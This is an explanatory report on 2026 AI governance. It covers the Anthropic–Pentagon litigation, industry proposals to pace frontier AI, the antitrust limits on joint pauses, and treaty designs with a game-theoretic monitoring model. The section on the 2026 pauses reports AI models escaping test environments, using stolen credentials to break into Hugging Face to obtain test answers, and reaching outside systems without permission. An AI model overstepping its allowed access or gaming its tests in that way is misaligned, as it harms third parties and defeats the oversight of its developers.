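Anthropic sued in California and Washington, D.C., because the Pentagon had used two laws against it. Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the measures before her in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that the designation went beyond what the law allowed, since the law was aimed at sabotage by an "adversary". The day after Hegseth formally approved the designation, his negotiator emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

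On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude and bar contractors from using it for Pentagon work, but does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

The ruling depended on the meaning of "manipulate". RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) explains that the law covers technology if someone may manipulate its design in ways that affect how it works. The majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, even if Anthropic had "noble intentions". The judges saw no conflict with the California ruling, because this law does not require an adversary or a bad motive.

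If that reasoning stands, the limit that is easiest to enforce without monitoring the customer also carries the greatest legal risk for the supplier. OpenAI might be exposed too, since it supplies safety-trained models and controls their safeguards, although the Pentagon has accepted that arrangement. Anthropic told the court that the court's interpretation could reach "every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

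On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse judged a rehearing likely (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

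### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon mainly argues that an elected government should decide how the military fights. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over operations and said that "unelected tech executives" would not determine the fate of the armed forces. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which supported the government in the Washington case, makes the point more carefully. It accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argues that the company should not make itself part of military systems while keeping a "private veto over lawful operations".

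The argument is strongest where a company would have to approve a decision during an operation. The Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, said Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that the military could call it in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. A commander under attack could not safely depend on that call. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. According to RedState, media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. But Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

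Amodei replied that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He treated the two prohibitions as conditions of sale that the Pentagon knew in advance and could reject by choosing another supplier. OpenAI also says it supports democratic control, but it kept the right to run its own safeguards, so both companies retained some power over what the military could do with their models.

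The democratic argument is much weaker against fixed limits than against approval by telephone. A supplier that states its limits before the sale leaves the government free to buy elsewhere, which it can do without punishing the supplier. Under "all lawful uses", the Pentagon's own lawyers are also the first to judge what the law allows, often in secret. Congress is elected too, and it could pass a law forbidding mass surveillance with purchased data or restricting autonomous weapons. Such a law would bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied the model, so no supplier could win the work by accepting weaker limits.

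## Proposals by AI companies to slow down together

A law could slow every American developer at once, but Congress has not passed one. In 2026, staff and leaders at several companies proposed slowing down together, or at least preparing to. OpenAI and Anthropic also delayed some of their own work without waiting for others, which tests more directly whether restraint has to be mutual.

### Anthropic's conditional offer

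In June 2026, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor. They wrote that this had not happened but could come sooner than most institutions were ready for. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its software, and a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark conceded that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

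The essay ends with an offer. If developers had reliable ways to check on one another, Anthropic expects that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" as long as others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Appendix A of Anthropic's safety policy contains no commitment to delay in a close race with a careless rival, and the June offer would cover that case if the rival stopped too. Favaro and Clark set four conditions:

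1. Several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier must take part, in more than one country.
2. They must agree to stop under the same conditions.
3. Each must be able to verify that the others have really stopped.
4. Nobody may be able to use the slowdown as cover for jumping ahead in secret.

The proposals don't specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. The trigger alone could determine who gains. If everyone stops when the first developer reaches a dangerous capability, the leader keeps its lead. If each developer stops only when its own model reaches that capability, the others catch up while the leader waits. Both rules satisfy the second condition, and they differ in the same way as the freeze and the ceiling that divide the United States and China.

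Favaro and Clark also explain why Anthropic does not pause alone. It could do so immediately, but they think this would "accomplish much less" because another company would take the lead and the world would be no closer to a joint decision. They expect verification to be harder than it was for missiles, because training runs are easier to hide than silos, the chips have many ordinary uses, and a developer that cheated could take the lead. They cite the INF Treaty as proof that rivals can build a verification system, but add that similar systems took decades, which AI developers do not have.

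Fortune (2026) described the essay as a call for an industry-wide pause, though Favaro and Clark did not go that far. It also noted that Anthropic, then valued at almost $1 trillion, was preparing to sell shares to the public. A Council on Foreign Relations article treated the offer as a proposal for "an extremely complex process of AI arms control".

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that companies and countries are under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to deliberately slow frontier AI development as a whole. They asked the US government to "support an international effort" to develop those technical and political tools.

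The signatories wanted the option to slow down later, with a third party to support it, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic founders signed the statement, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces an early count based on LinkedIn staff numbers. By that count, about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. xAI was conspicuously missing. The statement had 1,324 signatures by the time the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it.

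Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the request. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed with White House officials the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

In a 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked developers to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer stopped. More senior people from the companies signed the 2026 statement, partly because it asked for less. Mowshowitz considers the smaller request a strength, because people who doubt that a slowdown is needed can still agree to prepare for one. Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, accused the signatories of understating the danger. He argued that if engineers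 disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapse, someone would close it immediately.

The statement is good evidence that many people building these systems believe slowing down alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage. OpenAI nevertheless slowed down alone within weeks.

### The pauses of 2026

That July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, had escaped from a closed test environment. The models found a previously unknown software flaw that gave them internet access, then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face and get the answers to the hacking test they were taking. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

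OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running code in its research systems or using tools that might reach the internet. It restored some of this work under tighter controls and reviewed the rest case by case. The two-week halt applied to reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for completing tasks) on the newest models OpenAI planned to release. Much of the work on its Astra model was still on hold on 18 August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI later acknowledged that the pause "did not halt all research".

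The September pause was shorter but broader. On 20 September an AI agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, without access to the live internet. It found a gap in the filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other work on its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. It also decided never to resume training the model involved, even though training had correctly penalised what the model did.

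Before restarting training on 1 October, OpenAI had its own AI agents attack the remaining connections between its training systems and the outside world. The agents found weaknesses in almost every connection, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI now trains its frontier models entirely offline.

Anthropic reported four incidents of its own, in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. In August, though, it saw no need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. It later postponed training for its next frontier model.

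| Company and date | What stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | Two weeks; the largest planned run stayed on hold for longer | Smaller training runs, tests and some other research |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Work on less capable models |
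| Anthropic, November | The first stage of training for its next frontier model | At least six weeks, until January 2027 | Safety and security work, with over 100 extra staff |

These delays refute the claim that a developer will restrain itself only if its rivals do. OpenAI stopped work central to its business even though its closest competitor saw no reason to and no one had promised to wait. It described the "great cost and delays" to its research.

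The pauses support a weaker version of the claim, however. OpenAI was guarding against a danger that fell largely on itself, and it could decide alone when the repairs were good enough to resume. The danger from recursive self-improvement would fall on the whole world, and no single repair would end it. A company that stopped for that reason would bear most of the burden of waiting and receive only a small part of the benefit. OpenAI's two halts, which lasted less than four weeks in total, are weak evidence of whether it would stop alone for a year.

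### Why American law discourages a joint pause

Competitors who agree to produce less can charge more. If a region's only two cement makers each agree to shut a kiln, builders will pay more for cement. In an agreement to pause AI development, companies likewise promise one another not to develop or release products. The agreement could also let them keep selling their existing models without fear that a rival will release a better one.

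Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, an approach called the rule of reason. They treat a few kinds of agreement, including price-fixing and limits on output, as illegal "per se", without weighing benefits against harm. Felstead (2026), in the Lawfare analysis *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat a joint pause as illegal per se.

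Safety might be a poor defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous construction. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more generous to AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mainly on people outside any transaction. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

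The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is little risk because there is no agreement. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, and the auditor calls the pauses, the risk is greater because one company's failed test holds back another's product. A formal agreement among the developers is the riskiest arrangement. It would need firm commitments, notices, inspections and penalties to work, and all of these would help a plaintiff prove that the developers had agreed to limit output.

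American antitrust law thus allows companies to slow down in parallel, but they could be punished for agreeing that each will slow down only if the others do. In September, state lawmakers urged frontier developers to immediately set up a "mutually agreed" framework for pacing AI development, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), which may have put the companies in an awkward position.

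Amodei asked the federal government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman said that safety work need not wait for one, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Altman is right about some of the work, since OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without a waiver. But they used only models already on the market, possibly from legal caution, as an earlier Lawfare article suggests. The companies were also unsure how much they could lawfully share about attempts to copy their models, according to the International Center for Law & Economics. An agreement to stop training would carry much more legal risk than testing each other's models or sharing that information.

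On 18 September, chatbot subscribers filed the lawsuit in the Associated Press's headline against the four companies, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. Public support alone looks like weak evidence, since executives can hold the same opinion without having agreed on anything. American courts also generally protect competitors who jointly petition the government, as the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" did. No court appears to have ruled on the claim by early December.

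A waiver from the Justice Department might not have prevented the suit, because private customers and state attorneys general can bring their own cases. The department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) have opened an inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors, and Felstead hopes the guidance will cover safety. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce questionnaire opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance.

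Felstead's cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop when their models pass a set danger threshold. Companies would not be conspiring by obeying it, and it would also bind those unwilling to sign an agreement. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, says OpenAI wants to work with Congress on mandatory safety rules based on what models can do, though such rules need not include a duty to stop.

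### A common limit on training

On 22 November, Pachocki proposed "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI. Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* reports that he would base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word or piece of a word. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Altman supported the idea, but that Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date.

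He wrote that further transformative capabilities might appear once log perplexity falls to between about 0.68 and 0.7. In the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objects that this measure would treat the two leading companies differently. Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token.

Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total error of 91 on the logarithmic scale. One divides the passage into 130 tokens, so its average error is 0.70 per token. The other divides it into 182 tokens, so its average is 0.50. Setting the same limit of 0.68 for both would stop the second developer and let the first continue, though neither model is better at predicting the passage.

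Developers could correct for this by dividing the error by the number of characters instead of tokens. They would also need a test passage that none of their models had seen in training. Pachocki's proposal allows for such corrections, since he wants to use perplexity together with other measurements. Any common limit would still restrict the leading developer first.

### What companies have signed

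The agreements AI companies have signed are much milder. On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Donald Trump. Under the accord, developers of frontier models are to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor and report to an independent committee of the board. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Altman sees the accord as a place to discuss Pachocki's proposal.

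Trump called the accord "morally binding". It contains no penalties and does not settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026). It also does not limit what anyone may train, so rivals could all sign it without giving up any part of their core programmes.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

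Google and Meta had signed the White House accord six weeks earlier, so they do not reject all voluntary commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Call although Google and Meta did not, which suggests that companies do not insist that every rival sign when a commitment requires little of them. Neither document shows whether they would insist on this before promising to stop training.

### What a conditional promise is worth

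Critics charge that a promise to pause if everyone else does requires nothing of a company until the others pause. In the meantime, Anthropic can keep training models and still get credit for being willing to stop. It wrote only that it "expects" it would pause, and it had withdrawn a firmer promise four months earlier. Scott Bessent's remark that the United States cannot pause because China won't also requires nothing of him, since nobody can test what he would do if China agreed.

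The reply is that rivals learn from such a promise what Anthropic would match. This can matter if each company would prefer a joint pause to racing ahead alone. Suppose a company values a joint pause at 3, racing while its rival pauses at 2, a race between both at 1, and pausing alone at 0. If it thinks the rival will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 1 + *p*, so it should pause when *p* is above one half. A believable offer that raised its estimate from 40 to 60 percent would lead it to pause instead of race. If each company instead preferred racing ahead alone to a joint pause, as in the prisoner's dilemma, an offer to match would help only if the companies could also detect and respond to cheating.

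Even in the friendlier game, rivals have to believe the offer. A company that secretly planned to race would also like its rivals to pause, so it might make the same offer. Rivals would learn more from how much money and effort the company put into making the condition possible. Favaro and Clark promised research on verification and meetings with other developers, which takes some effort but demands much less of Anthropic than opening its data centres to inspectors. OpenAI's pauses are also useful evidence, because they showed that it could halt its most important training when it wanted to.

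Competitors could plan around Anthropic's offer if it named the companies it would match, the models it would stop training and the day it would begin, but these details would also add legal risk. In 2006 the FTC settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts. Valassis's chief executive had told investors on a call the terms on which the company would end a price war with its main rival. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, although the rival had not accepted. Anthropic's offer carries much less legal risk because it names no rival, price or date and concerns safety.

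## A treaty to pause frontier AI, worked through in numbers

The United States and China have so far accepted only limits that leave each free to train any model it likes, and the accords that AI companies have signed do the same. Two detailed proposals would end that freedom. In November 2025, researchers at MIRI drafted a treaty to delay superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task), for decades if necessary. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, published Plan A, which would delay superintelligence until 2040. No government has adopted either, so neither is evidence against the claim that rivals protect their core programmes. But both describe in detail what a limit on those programmes would involve, and an economist has since modelled how long such a limit might last.

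### The MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China and open to every country. The two main rivals would have equal rights. Both would be first members of the coalition's Executive Council, and each could veto any decision. Other countries would have fewer rights, since they could suggest amendments but not vote on them.

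The main limit applies to the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model.

| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is above the upper threshold, so developers would have to train smaller models than some they already had. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one, so a hobbyist with an unmonitored cluster could not train a large model quickly.

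The draft would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer need approval.

People could still run existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems for medicine or self-driving cars. The permission to run existing models rests on a 2025 judgement that they could do little to advance AI research. Scher and colleagues warn that once models can automate much of that research, a treaty would also have to control how people run them, which would require more invasive checks. That point may be close, since Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had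 met its own threshold for automated research.

The United States would give up more than China. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their proposal. American companies could keep running the better models they already had, so the gap would not close immediately, but they could no longer use their larger supply of chips to widen it.

Under the draft, a country that suspects a secret project can ask for an inspection, and inspectors must get access within 24 hours of approval. But the Executive Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own soil. Each would still depend heavily on its own intelligence services.

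### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A, a year-by-year story of what governments should do. Its six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In the story, the American and Chinese governments reach an agreement in 2029, without which superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. They let AI improve under joint limits until it matches top human experts in 2035, and then pause for five years while the expert-level models work on how to make superintelligence safe.

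Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, describes a ceiling on capability that both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba could train and sell any model below the ceiling, as long as they used monitored data centres. Other countries would follow the rules in return for access to the models and a share of the wealth, but would have little say.

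The treaty would let the follower catch up, as any shared limit does. Astral Codex Ten expects China to accept partly because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. The United States would give up its lead in exchange for time and visibility into Chinese data centres.

To make cheating hard, the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips and track down existing ones. By the plan's estimate, they could find 98.5 percent of the existing chips. The deal is also meant to be reversible. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, explains that if the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the computing power that the other had built since signing. This could be made possible by remote kill switches, or by having the United States put its new data centres in Mongolia and China put its own in Canada.

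| | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Members | All countries, with the United States and China in charge | The United States and China first, then others |
| Limit | Training operations and AI research | Capability, under a ceiling that rises until 2035 |
| Still allowed | Existing models, small and specialised training | Any model below the ceiling, in monitored data centres |
| American lead | Can no longer grow | Ends in a tie |
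| Answer to a breach or collapse | Sanctions, then sabotage, seizure or force | Destruction of computing power built since the deal |

### What a country would gain by cheating

Both proposals depend on a country having time to respond when its rival cheats. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how much time the country would have and how that changes during a pause. In the paper's scenario, two countries stop improving their models but continue safety research, and their stock of chips keeps growing. One country, the follower, starts six months behind the leader.

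If the follower secretly resumed work while the leader stood still, it would need 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. At first it would get 81 percent of its progress by copying what the leader had already worked out. As it drew closer it would have less left to copy, and its own slower research would have to do the rest. In a simplified version of the model, where the follower's own research runs at a constant speed *a* and copying closes a fraction *δ* of the gap *G* each month, the catch-up time is

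T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a).

When copying starts out about four times as fast as the follower's own research, this gives roughly twice the original lag.

Gan then puts a value on each outcome. Surviving is worth 1 to a country, and control over what follows is worth another 4. The two countries split that control equally unless one breaks out and takes it all. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

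| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and the rival does not answer | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival breaks out | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both would race and get 1.0.

### How much monitoring would be enough

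Suppose monitors would discover a secret programme at an average rate of *m* findings a month, and the rival has a response window of *w* months. The chance that they miss the programme for the whole window is e^(−mw). A cheater who escapes notice gets 3.2. If the monitors catch it in time, the rival restarts its own programme, and both get 1.0. On average, then, cheating is worth

1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−mw).

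Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5, so it is at least as good as cheating when e^(−mw) is no more than 1.5/2.2. Taking logarithms turns this into

mw ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383.

With a window of 12 months, monitoring must detect breaches at a rate of at least 0.383/12, or about 0.032 a month. At that rate, monitors would take 31 months on average to discover a breach, and would catch only 32 percent of cheaters within the window. This is enough to deter cheating because a cheater would gain only 0.7 if it escaped detection, by moving from 2.5 to 3.2, but would lose 1.5 if caught, by falling from 2.5 to 1.0.

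A government might still find this standard too weak. At the threshold, an attempted breakout would succeed 68 percent of the time, and the rival would hold back only if it had worked out that the gamble was not worth it. Leaders who doubted their rival's judgement would want much closer monitoring.

Both countries also have to accept the monitoring. Each gains 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race, and Gan sets each country's loss from monitoring at 27 times *m*. Neither will therefore accept more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings a month. The agreement works as long as deterring cheating takes less monitoring than that.

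### Why the agreement fails after 19 months

A pause stops the models from improving, but in Gan's example the stock of chips still doubles every six months. Research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so it doubles every year. A follower that began cheating two years into the pause would therefore do its own research four times as fast as one that began on the first day. Both the follower and the leader would start from where they were on the first day, but the follower would catch up sooner.

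| Months into the pause | Time for the follower to catch up | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

After two years, monitoring strict enough to deter a breakout would leave each country with 0.70, less than the 1.0 it would get from a race, so both would rather race. The two options are equally good when the window has shrunk to 0.383/0.056, or 6.9 months, which happens in month 18.9.

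Comparing the two countries' best models would give no warning of this, because the visible gap would be the same in month 19 as on the first day. A rule that seemed adequate at the start could also become useless. If the agreement allowed a year to detect and answer a breach, and the follower began to cheat in month 12, the cheating could be discovered ten months later, within the time allowed but after the follower had overtaken the leader.

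Month 18.9 is the result of an example, not a forecast. Gan chose the payoffs, the risks in the table and the price of monitoring, and writes that the values for survival and control are not based on evidence. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from judgements by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes that the leader can restart instantly, that monitors never raise a false alarm, and that the follower has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. The fixed payoffs describe one decision at a time, so they leave out the prospect of yearly renewal, which might help sustain the agreement.

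The breakout is also worth 3.2 only if a temporary lead is itself decisive, perhaps because the follower could use it for a crippling cyberattack. In the simulation, a follower that overtook the frozen leader would slow down because it would no longer have the leader's ideas to copy. The leader would still be first to reach AI that surpasses experts in every field, even if it waited until the scheduled end of a 36-month pause.

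The date depends much more on these choices than the shrinking of the window does. Growing computing power alone shrinks the window, and this affects both proposals.

### Ways to make it last longer

If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would hold through month 31.8, after which a 36-month pause would end before a cheater could catch up. The agreement could not begin if the cost doubled. Kokotajlo's estimates for Plan A are encouraging. He expects the initial verification equipment to cost less than $10 billion and verification to add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. In Gan's example, by contrast, monitoring on the first day of the pause uses up more than half of each country's gain. Neither figure includes the secrets a country might reveal to inspectors.

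The countries could also agree to do the same amount of safety research and let inspectors check it. This is a rare term that both serves the treaty's purpose and helps hold it together. In the simulation, it cuts the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month joint pause by 32 percent. That lowers the 10 percent risk in the payoffs to 6.8 percent and raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country then has less reason to cheat and is willing to pay more for monitoring, so the agreement lasts until month 25.5.

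If the leader needed one month to restart, the agreement would last only until month 14.8. If the leader needed two months, or if computing power doubled every three months instead of every six, the agreement would fail in month 10.9.

The MIRI draft would limit the growth in computing power by letting the Executive Council cap the number of AI chips made each year, to prevent a sudden breakout, and by banning research on more efficient chips. In Gan's model, if computing power stopped growing, the window would start somewhat longer than 12 months and would not shrink. Plan A would let computing power grow, but if the deal collapsed, a rival able to destroy everything built since the deal could undo that growth.

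Gan's cheater also has more resources than Plan A would allow, because it secretly runs its normal research programme at full strength. The AI Futures Project expects a cheater to have only the 1.5 percent of chips that inspectors missed. If research speed is proportional to the square root of computing power, such a project would do its own research at about 12 percent of normal speed, although it could still copy existing methods. This is one reason the AI Futures Project thinks a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach superintelligence, while Gan's follower needs at most a year to catch up with the leader. A five-year pause looks feasible only if inspectors can find nearly all the chips.

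### Why equal rivals need more monitoring

The response window in Gan's main example is long because the follower is weak, with few chips and a reliance on copying. Equals may therefore not be the best partners for a treaty, even though equal terms would burden them about equally. In the next table, the follower is still six months behind but has a stronger research programme of its own.

| Follower's initial progress from copying | Time to catch up at the start | Last month the agreement holds |
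|---|---|---|
| 81 percent (main example) | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
| 61 percent | 9.1 months | 8.0 |
| 41 percent | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| None, with half the leader's computing power | 6.0 months | never |
| None, with equal computing power | 4.4 months | never |

To deter a follower with as much computing power as the leader, monitors would have to produce about 2.7 times as many findings as in the main example, more than either country would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, the two countries could at least begin an agreement.

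Rivals with equally good models face an even harder problem, because whichever one cheats is immediately ahead. If any lead were decisive, no amount of monitoring would deter cheating. If a decisive lead meant being 12 months of normal progress ahead, the agreement would last until month 12.4, but if six months were enough, it could not start.

The agreement does last longer when the two countries expect equal shares of control after a race. If the leader expected 55 percent instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperating and more from a breakout, and the agreement would fail in month 10.8. At 60 percent, it would fail in month 2.9. So the most durable agreement in this model is between a strong country and a weaker one that would still do well in a race, and such pairs may be unusual.

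This is awkward for Plan A, which would let China catch up to the common ceiling and make the two countries roughly equal by 2035, just when the long pause begins. Parity makes the deal attractive to Beijing, but it also leaves each side less time to respond to a breach. This lends some support to McGuire's case for widening the American lead before negotiating, since a wider lead gives the United States more time. But if it also made the United States more confident of winning a race, China would have less to gain from an agreement.

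Gan finds that halving the rate of copying adds 2.9 months to the follower's catch-up time, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds only 1.3. Gan treats these as rough stand-ins for protecting algorithms and restricting hardware. Plan A would instead expose algorithms, because it requires AI research to be open so that each country can see what the other is doing.

### Whether a country would really restart

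In Gan's game, the only punishment for cheating is that the other country restarts its own development. This is reciprocity in its simplest form, and it deters only if the cheater believes its rival would restart. Once the leader discovers a breach, it can race for a payoff of 1.0 or keep waiting for a payoff of 0.6. Restarting wins back its half of control, worth 1.2 after allowing for the 40 percent chance of catastrophe. It also adds 0.6 in development costs and 0.2 for the greater danger to the leader's survival, which leaves a net gain of 0.4 and makes the threat credible.

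If the chance of catastrophe in a race passed about 53 percent, with the other numbers unchanged, that margin would disappear and a country would rather go on waiting. It would lose its share of control but be more likely to survive.

The AI Futures Project's estimate of the risk is higher. Gan used its scenario to set the risk at 75 percent if one country develops at full speed and 80 percent if two countries race. With that estimate in the payoffs, the leader would not restart development at first, so a discovered cheater would have nothing to fear. The threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months, when safety research has made a race more survivable. The agreement then holds until month 10.4, but it could not protect its members during the first half-year.

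If development at full speed carried a lower, 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the threat to restart would be credible from the first day, but avoiding a race would be worth much less. The agreement would last until month 0.1 at the original price of monitoring. An agreement enforced by the threat to restart therefore needs a danger large enough that both countries will pay for monitoring to avoid it, but small enough that each would face it to punish the other.

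Scher and colleagues believe that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably cause human extinction. A government that shared this belief would not respond to a rival's project by starting its own, so the MIRI draft relies on other punishments. Members would begin with sanctions and could escalate to sabotaging the project by hacking, seizing its chips or bombing its data centres. The target would have promised in advance not to treat such an attack as aggression. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and the others could still attack it if it later worked towards superintelligence. The obligation not to build superintelligence would therefore continue even for a country that had left, unlike conditional restraint, which ends when the rival breaks the deal.

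A threat of force can also lack credibility when both sides have nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and of Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. American and Chinese leaders might hesitate to bomb data centres in each other's countries, even if both had signed a treaty that allowed it. A threat to sabotage a project by hacking is more credible, though hacking may only delay the project.

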